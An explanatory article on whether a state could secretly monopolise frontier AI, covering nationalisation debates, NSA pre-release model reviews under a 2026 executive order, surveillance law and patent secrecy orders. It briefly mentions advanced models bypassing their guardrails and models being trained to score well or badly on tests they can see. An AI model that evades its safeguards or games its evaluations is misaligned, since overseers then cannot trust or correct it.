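# Government monopoly on advanced AI through secret programmes

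## What a government monopoly on advanced AI would be

A government monopoly on advanced AI would mean that one state alone held the most capable AI systems of its time. No state is known to have one. Private companies build the leading systems and sell access to customers that include governments. Several writers have nevertheless expected a state to try for a monopoly, probably in secret, since a state that wants to stay ahead has little reason to publish what it knows. Most of the documented legal powers for such an attempt are American, as are most of the leading companies, so most of the discussion is about the United States.

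### Models, compute and secrets

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Each consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, computers run a huge body of text and other data through the model, compare its predictions of what comes next with what does come next, and adjust the weights after each error. Later stages train the model to follow instructions, write software or work on one problem for hours. The processing power needed for training is called compute, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres.

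Pretraining a frontier model takes so much compute that few organisations can afford it, which leaves a government that wants to be the only holder with a small number of sites to watch. But the finished weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without paying for the training. The government therefore has to guard against theft as much as against rival developers.

A state classifies information by restricting it to people with official clearance and punishing disclosure. Intelligence agencies also divide their secrets into compartments and give cleared staff access only to those their jobs require, a rule known as "need to know" (Fortune, 2026). An AI assistant that had learned all of an agency's secrets could reveal any of them to any analyst who asked, and "compartmentalization goes out the window", in the words of Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI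 infrastructure company. A secret state programme would therefore have to protect the information its model had learned as well as how the model worked.

The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb with British and Canadian help. The United States concealed the work even from the Soviet Union, then an ally. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them building and running its facilities. It gave the United States a monopoly that lasted from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

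During the Second World War, the existence of the Manhattan Project was secret. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, now has a public website, and only the content of its weapons work remains classified. A government could hide an AI programme's existence or only the content of its work, but hiding only the content is far easier to keep up if the programme needs a large data centre.

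### Degrees of monopoly

A "government AI project" can mean arrangements that differ greatly in what they leave to private companies. The mildest is a classified state laboratory that works alongside the companies without restricting them. Small state efforts of this general kind exist in the open. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) described a prototype that the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, trained together in a single run while each kept its data on its own machines. No law protects a laboratory like this from competition, so it has a monopoly only while its models are better than everyone else's.

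Under soft nationalisation, a government uses a wide range of policy levers to increase its control over an industry without fully owning it. Cheng and Katzke (2024), who defined the term this way in *Soft Nationalization*, contrasted it with total nationalisation, in which the state takes over both ownership and control. They sorted the levers into thirteen groups, each running from mild to severe. Oversight ranges from access to monitoring data to permanent government liaisons inside a laboratory, much like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors. Limits on development start with a duty to report large training runs, move on to prior approval and licensing, and end with a ban on training above some threshold.

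"Nationalisation" has no settled meaning in this debate. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, a free-market critique, counts equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships as "soft" nationalisation. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word hides about as much as it explains. Cheng and Katzke's sense is more useful for discussing monopoly, because owning shares in a company doesn't necessarily give a government any say over its models, and a government can decide who gets those models without owning shares.

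AI development is centralised when only one project in a country or alliance may pretrain frontier models, though other companies might still adapt and sell what it produces. Requiring every developer to pass a safety review before a large training run is not centralisation, however strict the review, since several developers can pass it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, used a narrower definition, a single project under direct government control. A private company licensed by the state as the only builder would meet the first definition but perhaps not the second. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concluded, very tentatively, that one Western project would not be better than several.

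The most severe measure is a legal ban on all other development. A centralised project implies some ban of this kind, but a state could also forbid frontier training on safety grounds and do none itself, in which case nobody would hold a monopoly. A government could also impose a ban in effect, without a statute that calls it one. Hastings-Woodhouse pointed to the Defense Production Act, under which the US president can compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and can control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government used the act to take up the necessary computing resources, private developers would have nothing to train on. On a literal reading the act seems to allow this, though Hastings-Woodhouse noted that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

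All of these arrangements apply only within a country's borders. Even a perfectly enforced American ban would leave Chinese developers free to continue, so a national monopoly becomes a world monopoly only if the country is already ahead and can stop others from copying its models or catching up.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described much of this scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than any human. He thought governments would likely try to nationalise any project on their territory that they believed was close to a "takeoff", a possible rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A powerful state might also target projects abroad through espionage, bribery or force. Intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard for such projects at the time, which Bostrom attributed to a widely shared belief that superintelligence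 was not near. Once respected scientists commonly thought it was near, the major agencies would probably start to monitor the groups and individuals working on it, and a project that showed enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized". Governments might also regulate civilian work in sensitive areas or ban it outright.

Bostrom thought a government would probably try to nationalise a project near takeoff, and might try to nationalise one that was merely making good progress. He wrote that a state might miss its chance because its bureaucracy was rigid, the subject had become politically embarrassing, or its leaders disregarded sound intelligence. Even the Manhattan Project needed outside prompting. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a colleague, Eugene Wigner, to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt.

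Bostrom wrote that tracking the leading AI project might mean watching only the few best-resourced ones, but that preventing all unauthorised work would require much more comprehensive surveillance, because AI research needed no more than a personal computer. Developing new ideas still takes little equipment, but frontier models now need data centres, which makes the leading projects easier to find than Bostrom supposed.

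Carrigan, in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, called Bostrom's passage politically naive, mainly because it assumed that technology firms were not already closely tied to the national security state. As of 2026, that objection has held up better than the expectation of prompt nationalisation. American agencies buy, test and restrict the companies' models, but the most advanced companies are still privately owned.

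A 2018 essay by Alexey Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, starts from the pessimistic assumption that no self-improving superintelligence can be made safe. Someone would then have to use more limited AI to police the world's research and prevent one from being built. Turchin thought the secret service of a nuclear superpower was most likely to be the first to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow world domination. His candidates were the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Chinese government.

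Turchin lists many advantages that such an agency would have. A nuclear power already wants to dominate its rivals, or at least to keep them from dominating it. It has almost unlimited money compared with a company, a history of processing data better than civilians do, large computing resources and a concentration of experienced researchers. It can also combine its AI with assets that no company owns, such as nuclear weapons, sensor networks and the products of other secret programmes. It can read everything that an open research field publishes without having to share its own results, so Turchin concluded that it would always outperform the state of public knowledge. The essay presents this as the logical course for a hypothetical rational actor, but Turchin did not recommend it and warned that a state which overestimated its lead could start a world war.

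A secret agency would not necessarily stay ahead of outside researchers. It can match published work by reading it, but to get ahead it needs its own chips and researchers, and it may not even match companies that keep their best results secret. The argument that the government has more money has also weakened. Turchin put the NSA's budget at around $10 billion a year, while Cheng and Katzke counted more than $1 trillion of private funding in the frontier AI industry by 2024. One reader of Turchin's essay, who had worked in cryptography, wrote that the NSA was decades ahead of public research in that field, but got there with pure mathematicians and largely ignored academic work. The reader added that it was not hiring the engineers and programmers that AI requires.

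By 2024 the idea had entered policy debate. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would soon organise a "Manhattan Project for AI" and bring all frontier research into it. That year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work.

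Cheng and Katzke thought this was the wrong model. They argued that officials would worry about harming the private competition that had put the United States in the lead. The leading laboratories were closely integrated with some of the world's largest corporations, and a government that also wanted control of the chips would have to deal with Nvidia, then worth about $3 trillion. The government could meet most of its security aims more cheaply with rules and contracts, so they expected total nationalisation only as a last resort.

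### The strategy in five steps

Taken together, these accounts imply a strategy that a state could follow in whole or in part.

1. Observe private work. The state finds out who is ahead and by how much, through agreements, inspections or espionage. In 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to new models for security checks before release, according to MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*.
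2. Suppress or block it. The state prevents a publication, a patent, a sale or an export, as when the US government put export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026.
3. Absorb published research, and publish nothing in return.
4. Outbuild the companies, with more compute, better data or better staff than they have.
5. Take the companies over, by any means from binding contracts to outright ownership.

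The steps do not have to come in this order, and some of them conflict or make others unnecessary. A state that suppresses research heavily will soon have less published research to absorb, and one that takes over the leading company does not need to outbuild it. Observation supports all the other steps, because a government that does not know where the frontier is cannot block the right work or tell whether its own laboratory is ahead. Watching, blocking and reading do not by themselves produce a frontier model, so a state still has to build or seize one.

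A government could also take each step for ordinary reasons. One that only wanted to keep hackers out of hospitals and power grids would have good reason to test new models before their release, and every research group reads the literature. The early-access agreements of 2026 are therefore evidence of a capacity to observe, but very weak evidence of any plan for a monopoly.

### The position in December 2026

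The strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations University's account of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Companies also lead in hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading company machines had grown 2.7-fold a year since 2019, while that of the leading government and university machines had grown 1.9-fold a year. By March 2025 the largest known public-sector machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, had 22% of the computing performance of xAI's Colossus.

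The companies also hold stronger models than they release. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, cited reports that a successor to Anthropic's Mythos finished training in late June 2026 and faced no export controls. The institute described an "undisclosed-models loophole" in the government's oversight and proposed requiring companies to disclose any system that matches or exceeds their best existing one, whatever its stage of development.

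No government has announced a frontier model that it built itself. The US government publicly buys AI from companies. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, whose AI will run on the department's classified networks. Los Alamos National Laboratory has turned to OpenAI's models for its own classified system. The laboratory's parent, the Energy Department, leads the Genesis Mission. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes the mission as an effort to double scientific productivity with AI within a decade.

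Two episodes from 2026 suggest that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had no better model in reserve. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use. Within three days, the Pentagon was testing other models with 25 of its "power users" to find a replacement, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected it to take more than a month even to start moving away from Anthropic's products, which US forces were using in operations in Iran, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported. Separately, a US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems within hours, during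 tests that Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies. Agencies with an equally good model would presumably have found those weaknesses already.

This evidence is suggestive but falls well short of proof. Under need-to-know rules, the officials who choose software for the Pentagon would not hear of a secret model elsewhere in the government. An agency that had one might also avoid using it where doing so would reveal that it existed. During the Second World War, Britain kept its success against the German Enigma cipher secret from its ally, the Soviet Union.

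The public record also has large gaps. MediaPost noted that the full text of the War Department's classified agreements with Google and OpenAI has not been made public. UNU found that the companies have stopped disclosing training code, parameter counts (the number of weights), dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest systems. Outsiders cannot say exactly how advanced the best private systems are, which makes it even harder to tell whether a secret government programme has surpassed them.

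Turchin thought it useless to search open sources for the most serious state projects, because they would certainly be secret. Taken strictly, this claim cannot be tested, since finding nothing would count in its favour. A more useful question is how large a programme could stay hidden. A few dozen people adapting a company's model on a classified network would leave almost no trace, and agreements like those of 2026 could give them access to such models. A programme that pretrained frontier models from scratch would need a very large data centre, the electricity to run it, chips from a market in which Nvidia alone held about 80% in 2024, and specialists whose former colleagues would notice they had left. The public evidence therefore gives good reason to doubt that a programme of that size exists, but almost no reason to doubt that a small one does.

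## How a state agency can see what private AI developers are doing

A state that wants to match or overtake private AI developers needs to know how capable their best models are and how the companies built them. An agency can measure a model's capability by testing it. Training methods are much harder to learn, because companies guard them and few of the channels open to an American agency reveal them.

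### Public sources

An agency can start with public sources. Research papers explain methods in detail, but a company decides which results to publish and when. Job advertisements and staff moves show what a company is planning. A laboratory that starts hiring chip designers, for example, probably plans to make its own chips. Patent applications can add technical detail, and the government sees them before the public does.

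A large data centre is harder to conceal than a research idea because it needs land, planning permission and a connection to the electricity grid, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment. Analysts can roughly estimate the number of chips from the site's power supply. If each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site with 1 gigawatt of power can run about 500,000 of them. Multiplying their combined speed by the length of a training run gives an upper limit on the compute used to train a model.

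The true figure may be far below that limit. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and the two activities look much the same from outside. A company with a more efficient training method also gets a better model from the same chips. An agency that relied on public sources would know which companies had enough compute to lead, but not which one was leading.

### Mandatory reporting

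Between October 2023 and January 2025, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their largest training runs to the US government. Companies had to disclose any current or planned run that would use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how they protected them, and how the model performed when testers tried to make it do harm.

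Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster of that speed, running at its theoretical maximum, would need about 12 days to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable.

Because the rule covered plans, an agency could learn about a large training run before the model existed. But companies did not have to hand over their code or training data, and a developer that got strong results with less compute than the threshold did not have to report it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and told officials to end his predecessor's measures to regulate advanced AI (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

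### The executive order of June 2026

The administration became more cautious in 2026. Klare attributed the change partly to evidence that advanced models had bypassed their guardrails, and partly to the skill of Anthropic's Mythos model at finding flaws in software. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). An earlier draft would have given agencies 90 days with a new model before its release. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The signed order cut the period to 30 days, which David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed because companies could now take part without delaying their releases.

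The process starts with a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can hack. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, had 60 days to develop it with other agencies and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director in the White House and other officials. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

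A company can ask for an assessment while a model is under development. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", outside organisations that receive it before the public. The company and the government choose those partners together to protect critical infrastructure such as power grids.

The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order does not define "appropriate", so a company's protection depends on the terms it negotiates. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised developers to scrutinise those terms before opting in. The limits on use matter especially because an agency given a model for testing might also want to use it in operations.

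Section 3(c) states that the order does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. Both the May draft and the final order ruled out such an approval requirement.

Companies can refuse access, in which case the NSA would presumably have to wait for the model's release and test it as a customer. They cannot opt out of the label, however. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the NSA applies it using a benchmark that developers can neither see nor contest. Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary schemes tend to become expected practice once most of an industry has joined. The government also had other means of pressure. Ten days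 after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, and the company later made its own access commitments.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework, which sets out how the voluntary scheme works, by the 1 August 2026 deadline, but the White House did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Administration staff went over the final version with selected companies on 4 August, and those companies agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would receive the details, which left American allies and independent researchers to guess at them.

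People briefed on the meetings leaked some of the framework's contents to Axios. According to *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they said that it covers closed-source systems with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". This sounds broader than the hacking benchmark in the order. The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, but *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials have told companies they might include these models later. An agency can test an open-weight model after its release, as anyone can, but gets no advance notice of it.

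According to press reports collected in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the developer would hold the model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, log all access to it and restrict its own employees from using it. Officials from several parts of the administration would conduct the review. The executive order mentions government access but no restriction on the company's staff. If the reports are right, then for up to a month government testers could have freer use of a covered model than many of the people who built it.

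The NSA wants to see more than the models companies choose to submit. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in late August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba did not name the companies in talks with the agency or say whether any had shared an unreleased system.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. It said the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". If so, the voluntary scheme has sometimes worked like the approval system that section 3(c) disclaims. VandeHei did not name the models or say whether officials had ordered or persuaded the companies to hold them back.

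### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that opposes authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the framework's text, participants and legal authority, along with similar records on a government clearinghouse for software flaws. It made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September.

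Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argued that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies left out of the programme cannot know why. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or its thresholds. The group also distrusted the administration's motives. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) accused the administration of having already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology.

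The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government's index of the records lists the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft executive order that officials cited as the record on legal authority, and 28 messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

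The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners for early access more than a month before they finished the framework. This is better evidence that the scheme was operating than anything Kosiba said.

The government argued that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. It withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified records. In August a White House official had said the framework was unclassified but that this did not oblige the White House to "broadcast" it. An agency may classify a record after someone has requested it, but only under special procedures. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds as of 6 November.

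### Testing a model and learning how to build one

The NSA would learn a good deal about what a covered model can do from a month of access to it. Testers could set the model to attack copies of real networks, count the weaknesses it found, and compare it with other companies' models and the agency's own tools. The results would be a lower limit on its ability, since better instructions or more computing time might bring out skills the testers had missed.

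The agency would learn much less about how the company made the model. A model's answers do not show what data the company trained it on, which practice tasks taught it to work through long problems, or which experiments failed. Even the weights, which reveal a model's size and internal design, do not include the software that trained it. An agency with a copy of the weights could run and adapt the model, but to train a better one from scratch, it would have to rediscover much of what the company knew.

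An agency could train a new model on the answers of a stronger private one, a technique called distillation, and so copy some of its ability without learning how the developer produced it. With free use of a covered model for 30 days, an agency could collect a great many answers. The order's requirements on use might forbid that, but the terms are secret, so the public cannot check.

Testing also comes late, since by the time a company submits a model for review, its researchers are probably working on the successor. It also misses models that companies keep for internal use, because the order counts the 30 days back from the date a company plans to release a model to trusted partners. Pre-release testing is therefore useful to a state pursuing a monopoly for finding out which model to block or which company to take over, but it does little to help the state learn how to build a better model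 itself.

Companies sometimes tell the government about their research directly. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The NSA therefore learned about research in progress that no test of a finished model would have revealed. But it relied on the companies choosing to tell it, and they were presumably more willing to disclose the danger than the techniques.

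### Contracts

What an agency can see of the AI it buys depends on how the company delivers it. Defense One listed several arrangements that the NSA's "access" might cover. If the agency uses a service on the company's computers, it sees only the answers, and the company may be able to see its questions. If the company installs a version inside a government environment, the agency can keep its questions private and study the model at length. The agency might also receive access to the model to test the security of classified networks, which would show how well the model attacks real systems.

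The NSA was already using versions of Mythos experimentally in August 2026, despite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, according to New York Times reporting that Defense One summarised. A national security memorandum in June had directed agencies to give their staff the most advanced models without delay and to buy from several suppliers. Buying from several would also let an agency compare them.

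Contracts give an agency only a limited view of a developer's work. A customer usually gets only a finished model, and has no right to know how it was trained unless the contract grants one. Access can also end suddenly, as when parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the administration's export control dispute with Anthropic. An agency with enough money could offer to pay for broader rights, such as technical documentation or a permanent office at the laboratory, but a company with other customers can refuse.

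### Intelligence collection and its limits at home

An intelligence agency could try to steal information it cannot buy, by reading a company's internal messages or code, or by recruiting an employee. Espionage is the only channel that could reveal training methods without the company's knowledge. American law treats it very differently depending on whether the company is American or foreign.

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, a company incorporated in the United States generally counts as a "US person", as an American citizen does. To wiretap it for intelligence purposes, the government normally needs an order from a special court. The court must find probable cause to believe that the company is a foreign power or its agent, and being ahead in AI does not meet that test. Congress later added Section 702, which allows surveillance without individual warrants, but only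 against foreigners abroad.

Executive Order 12333, which sets rules for US intelligence agencies, bars them from collecting foreign intelligence inside the United States to learn about the domestic activities of US persons. It lets them collect information that is public or that a company consents to share. Voluntary agreements are therefore valuable to the NSA, because a company's consent allows the agency to lawfully collect much of what it otherwise could not.

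These protections have gaps. An agency that lawfully watches foreign hackers may see what they steal from an American laboratory, and surveillance of a foreign researcher can pick up messages to American colleagues. Agencies have also gone further than the public believed the law allowed. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the statute the government had relied on did not authorise the programme. The same leaks led to reports that the NSA had tapped links between Google's data centres outside the United States. There is no public evidence that the NSA has spied on an American AI company to obtain its training methods, but the law alone cannot rule out that possibility.

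American law allows the NSA to steal a Chinese company's training methods, but the agency has to ask an American company for them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese agency can demand help that an American one would have to negotiate. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies, much as American agencies do.

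### An evaluator that also spies

The NSA is clearly qualified to test how well AI can hack. It breaks into foreign networks, defends American military networks and employs many of the country's best codebreakers. VandeHei called it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models and deal with an encryption crisis. The NSA cites decades of experience and a "hacker mindset" that it applies to defence. Senator Ted Budd, a critic of the arrangement, praised the agency's cybersecurity expertise in a letter published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), while objecting to reports that the administration had told CAISI, the civilian testing centre, to stop publishing its findings.

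But the NSA also wants to use these models itself. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks (nominee's answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee, 2026). The agency expects AI to help its analysts sift data "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). It has also used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to reporting summarised by Defense One.

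A tester with those interests has reasons to act against the developers and the public. If a model finds a serious flaw in widely used software during the 30-day review, reporting it would protect everyone who runs the software, while keeping it secret would give the NSA a way into foreign computers. The agency also benefits from every extra week in which it has a powerful model and its targets do not. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or use it for espionage, but the NSA takes part and much of the process is secret.

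The agency has faced suspicion of this kind before. In 2013, press reports based on the Snowden documents indicated that it had promoted, as part of a US cryptographic standard, a method of generating random numbers with a flaw it could exploit. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian body that had published the standard, advised against using the method and later withdrew it. For similar reasons, Ropes & Gray expected that foreign companies might hesitate to submit models to an American intelligence agency.

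The encryption research of 2026 made the same conflict public. VandeHei reported that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China would steal it. A pause would protect bank accounts and private messages while their operators changed to stronger encryption, but it would also protect any lead the NSA had in breaking codes. The agency denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 8 December 2026) but did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). However, the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption, sooner than even the companies had expected, which it would have had little reason to do if it were concerned only with its own codebreaking.

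The administration defends its approach in general terms in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, arguing that more capable AI creates new threats that government and industry must meet together, and that the country must protect its companies' intellectual property from adversaries. There are also sound practical reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Developers cannot train a model to do well or badly on tests they have not seen, and foreign spies cannot learn from those tests which attacks the NSA knows. These arguments are much weaker for the rest of the framework, because publishing who reviews a model, how long they may keep it and what they may do with it would not help anyone to hack.

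The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed a way to keep the benchmark secret without having the NSA both set the standard and judge models by it. Government-funded research centres with security clearances would check the assessments, cleared agencies would keep the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This check would take time and money, though the centres already have secure facilities and Pentagon contracts. Those contracts also limit their independence, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon. One of the suggested centres, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, has long worked for the NSA.

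## How patent applications can be ordered secret

Testing a finished AI model reveals little about how the company trained it. A patent application can reveal the training method, because US law requires inventors to describe an invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it. Applications usually become public after 18 months, but security staff at the Patent Office read them much sooner and can show them to defence agencies. If one of those agencies believes that publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret.

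The power to order patent applications secret began as a temporary measure in the two world wars. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), an article in the law review *IDEA*, recounts that in 1951 the United States was about to sign a peace treaty with Japan, which would have ended the wartime rules and opened the files kept secret under them. Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act that year, extending the power into peacetime.

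### From filing to secrecy order

Suppose a start-up in California invents a training method that makes AI models much better at finding flaws in software. It has no government money or contracts. It applies for a patent so it can show the method to investors and customers without losing the rights to it.

Screeners at the Patent Office compare the application with a list of sensitive subjects, the Patent Security Category Review List. The current list is classified. The last edition that the public can read in full dates from 1971, and it includes chemical weapons, solar generators, computer-aided design and inflatable boats. The government released the 2009 edition with little legible beyond broad headings such as "Vehicles" and "Power Supply". The start-up's founders therefore cannot find out whether AI training is on the list.

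Section 181 of the U.S. patent statute, *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, sets out the next steps. If the Commissioner for Patents thinks publication might harm national security, the patent office opens the file to the Defense Department, the Energy Department (which inherited this role from the Atomic Energy Commission) and any other agency the president has designated. Each official who reads the file must sign and date an acknowledgment.

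By this stage, government officials can read the start-up's method in full, perhaps more than a year before any competitor can. Section 181 does not require anyone to tell the founders about the referral. It also sets no limit on what the officials may do with what they learn, although inventors can later claim payment if the government uses an invention it has ordered secret.

The agency then decides whether publication "would be detrimental to the national security". If it decides that it would, the Patent Office must issue the order, and no judge takes part. When the government has a property interest in the invention, as it often does in research it has paid for, the head of the agency only has to believe that publication *might* do harm. The government can therefore impose secrecy more easily on AI researchers with government contracts than on the start-up.

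The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three forms of secrecy order. The mildest, a type of export control, lets the applicant file in certain foreign countries and use the technical data widely, but forbids any disclosure that would be an unlawful export. A stricter form requires the applicant to handle the contents like any other classified material. The third, a general secrecy order, is used in all other cases, including whenever an agency outside the Defense Department requests the order.

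Under an export-type order, the start-up could still discuss its method with American investors. A general order would require it to get a permit before telling anyone new. In either case, it could probably keep training models with the method in its own data centre, because the orders restrict disclosure, not use.

### Renewal, penalties and compensation

An order lasts one year, and the Patent Office must renew it whenever the agency confirms that the national interest still requires secrecy. The law sets no limit on the number of renewals. An order in effect during a war or a declared national emergency can last, without renewal, until some months after the war or emergency ends. While an order is in effect, the examiner keeps working on the application but stops at the point where the office would normally grant a patent.

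Anyone who deliberately breaks an order risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The applicant can also lose the patent and any right to compensation. American inventors can't avoid an order by filing abroad, because they generally need a licence before they apply in another country. A US application counts as a request for that licence. The USPTO expects about 6,900 petitions a year from people who want a licence before they have filed in the United States, and 144 from people who mistakenly filed abroad without one and want it granted retroactively.

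The founders could petition the Patent Office to lift the order. The office would forward the petition to the defence agency that had asked for secrecy. If that failed, they could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, possibly without learning why the government had chosen their application. The Patent Office expects only five petitions a year to lift secrecy orders. Most orders cover inventions that the government sponsored, and those inventors have less reason to object, so the low number is not good evidence that applicants are content.

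The founders could claim compensation from the agency once their application was ready for a patent, and sue if the two sides could not agree. They could also wait for the government to lift the order and grant the patent, then go directly to court. Either way, they would have to prove the losses the order had caused. The order itself may keep an invention off the market, and Steve Hansen, a patent attorney, pointed out in *Your patent sucks* (2026) that losses are hardest to prove for an invention that has not reached the market, because there is no evidence of lost sales.

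A House committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real". Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force and settled in 2015 for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. The government can also ask a court to exclude evidence or dismiss a case to protect state secrets. It recently defeated a patent and copyright suit over identification software this way, Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reported, though nothing indicates that a secrecy order was involved.

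### The number of orders

A common estimate is that about 50 of the 600,000 patent applications filed each year end in a secrecy order. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) reports this figure in its account of a lawsuit in which patent staff argued that national security was a small part of their work. Robert Stoll, a former commissioner, stated in the same case that only a few dozen of roughly 10,000 employees deal with the Secrecy Act. Patent Office data in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show that the estimate fits fiscal 2020, but that new orders then rose every year until fiscal 2024.

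| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders in effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 6,471 |

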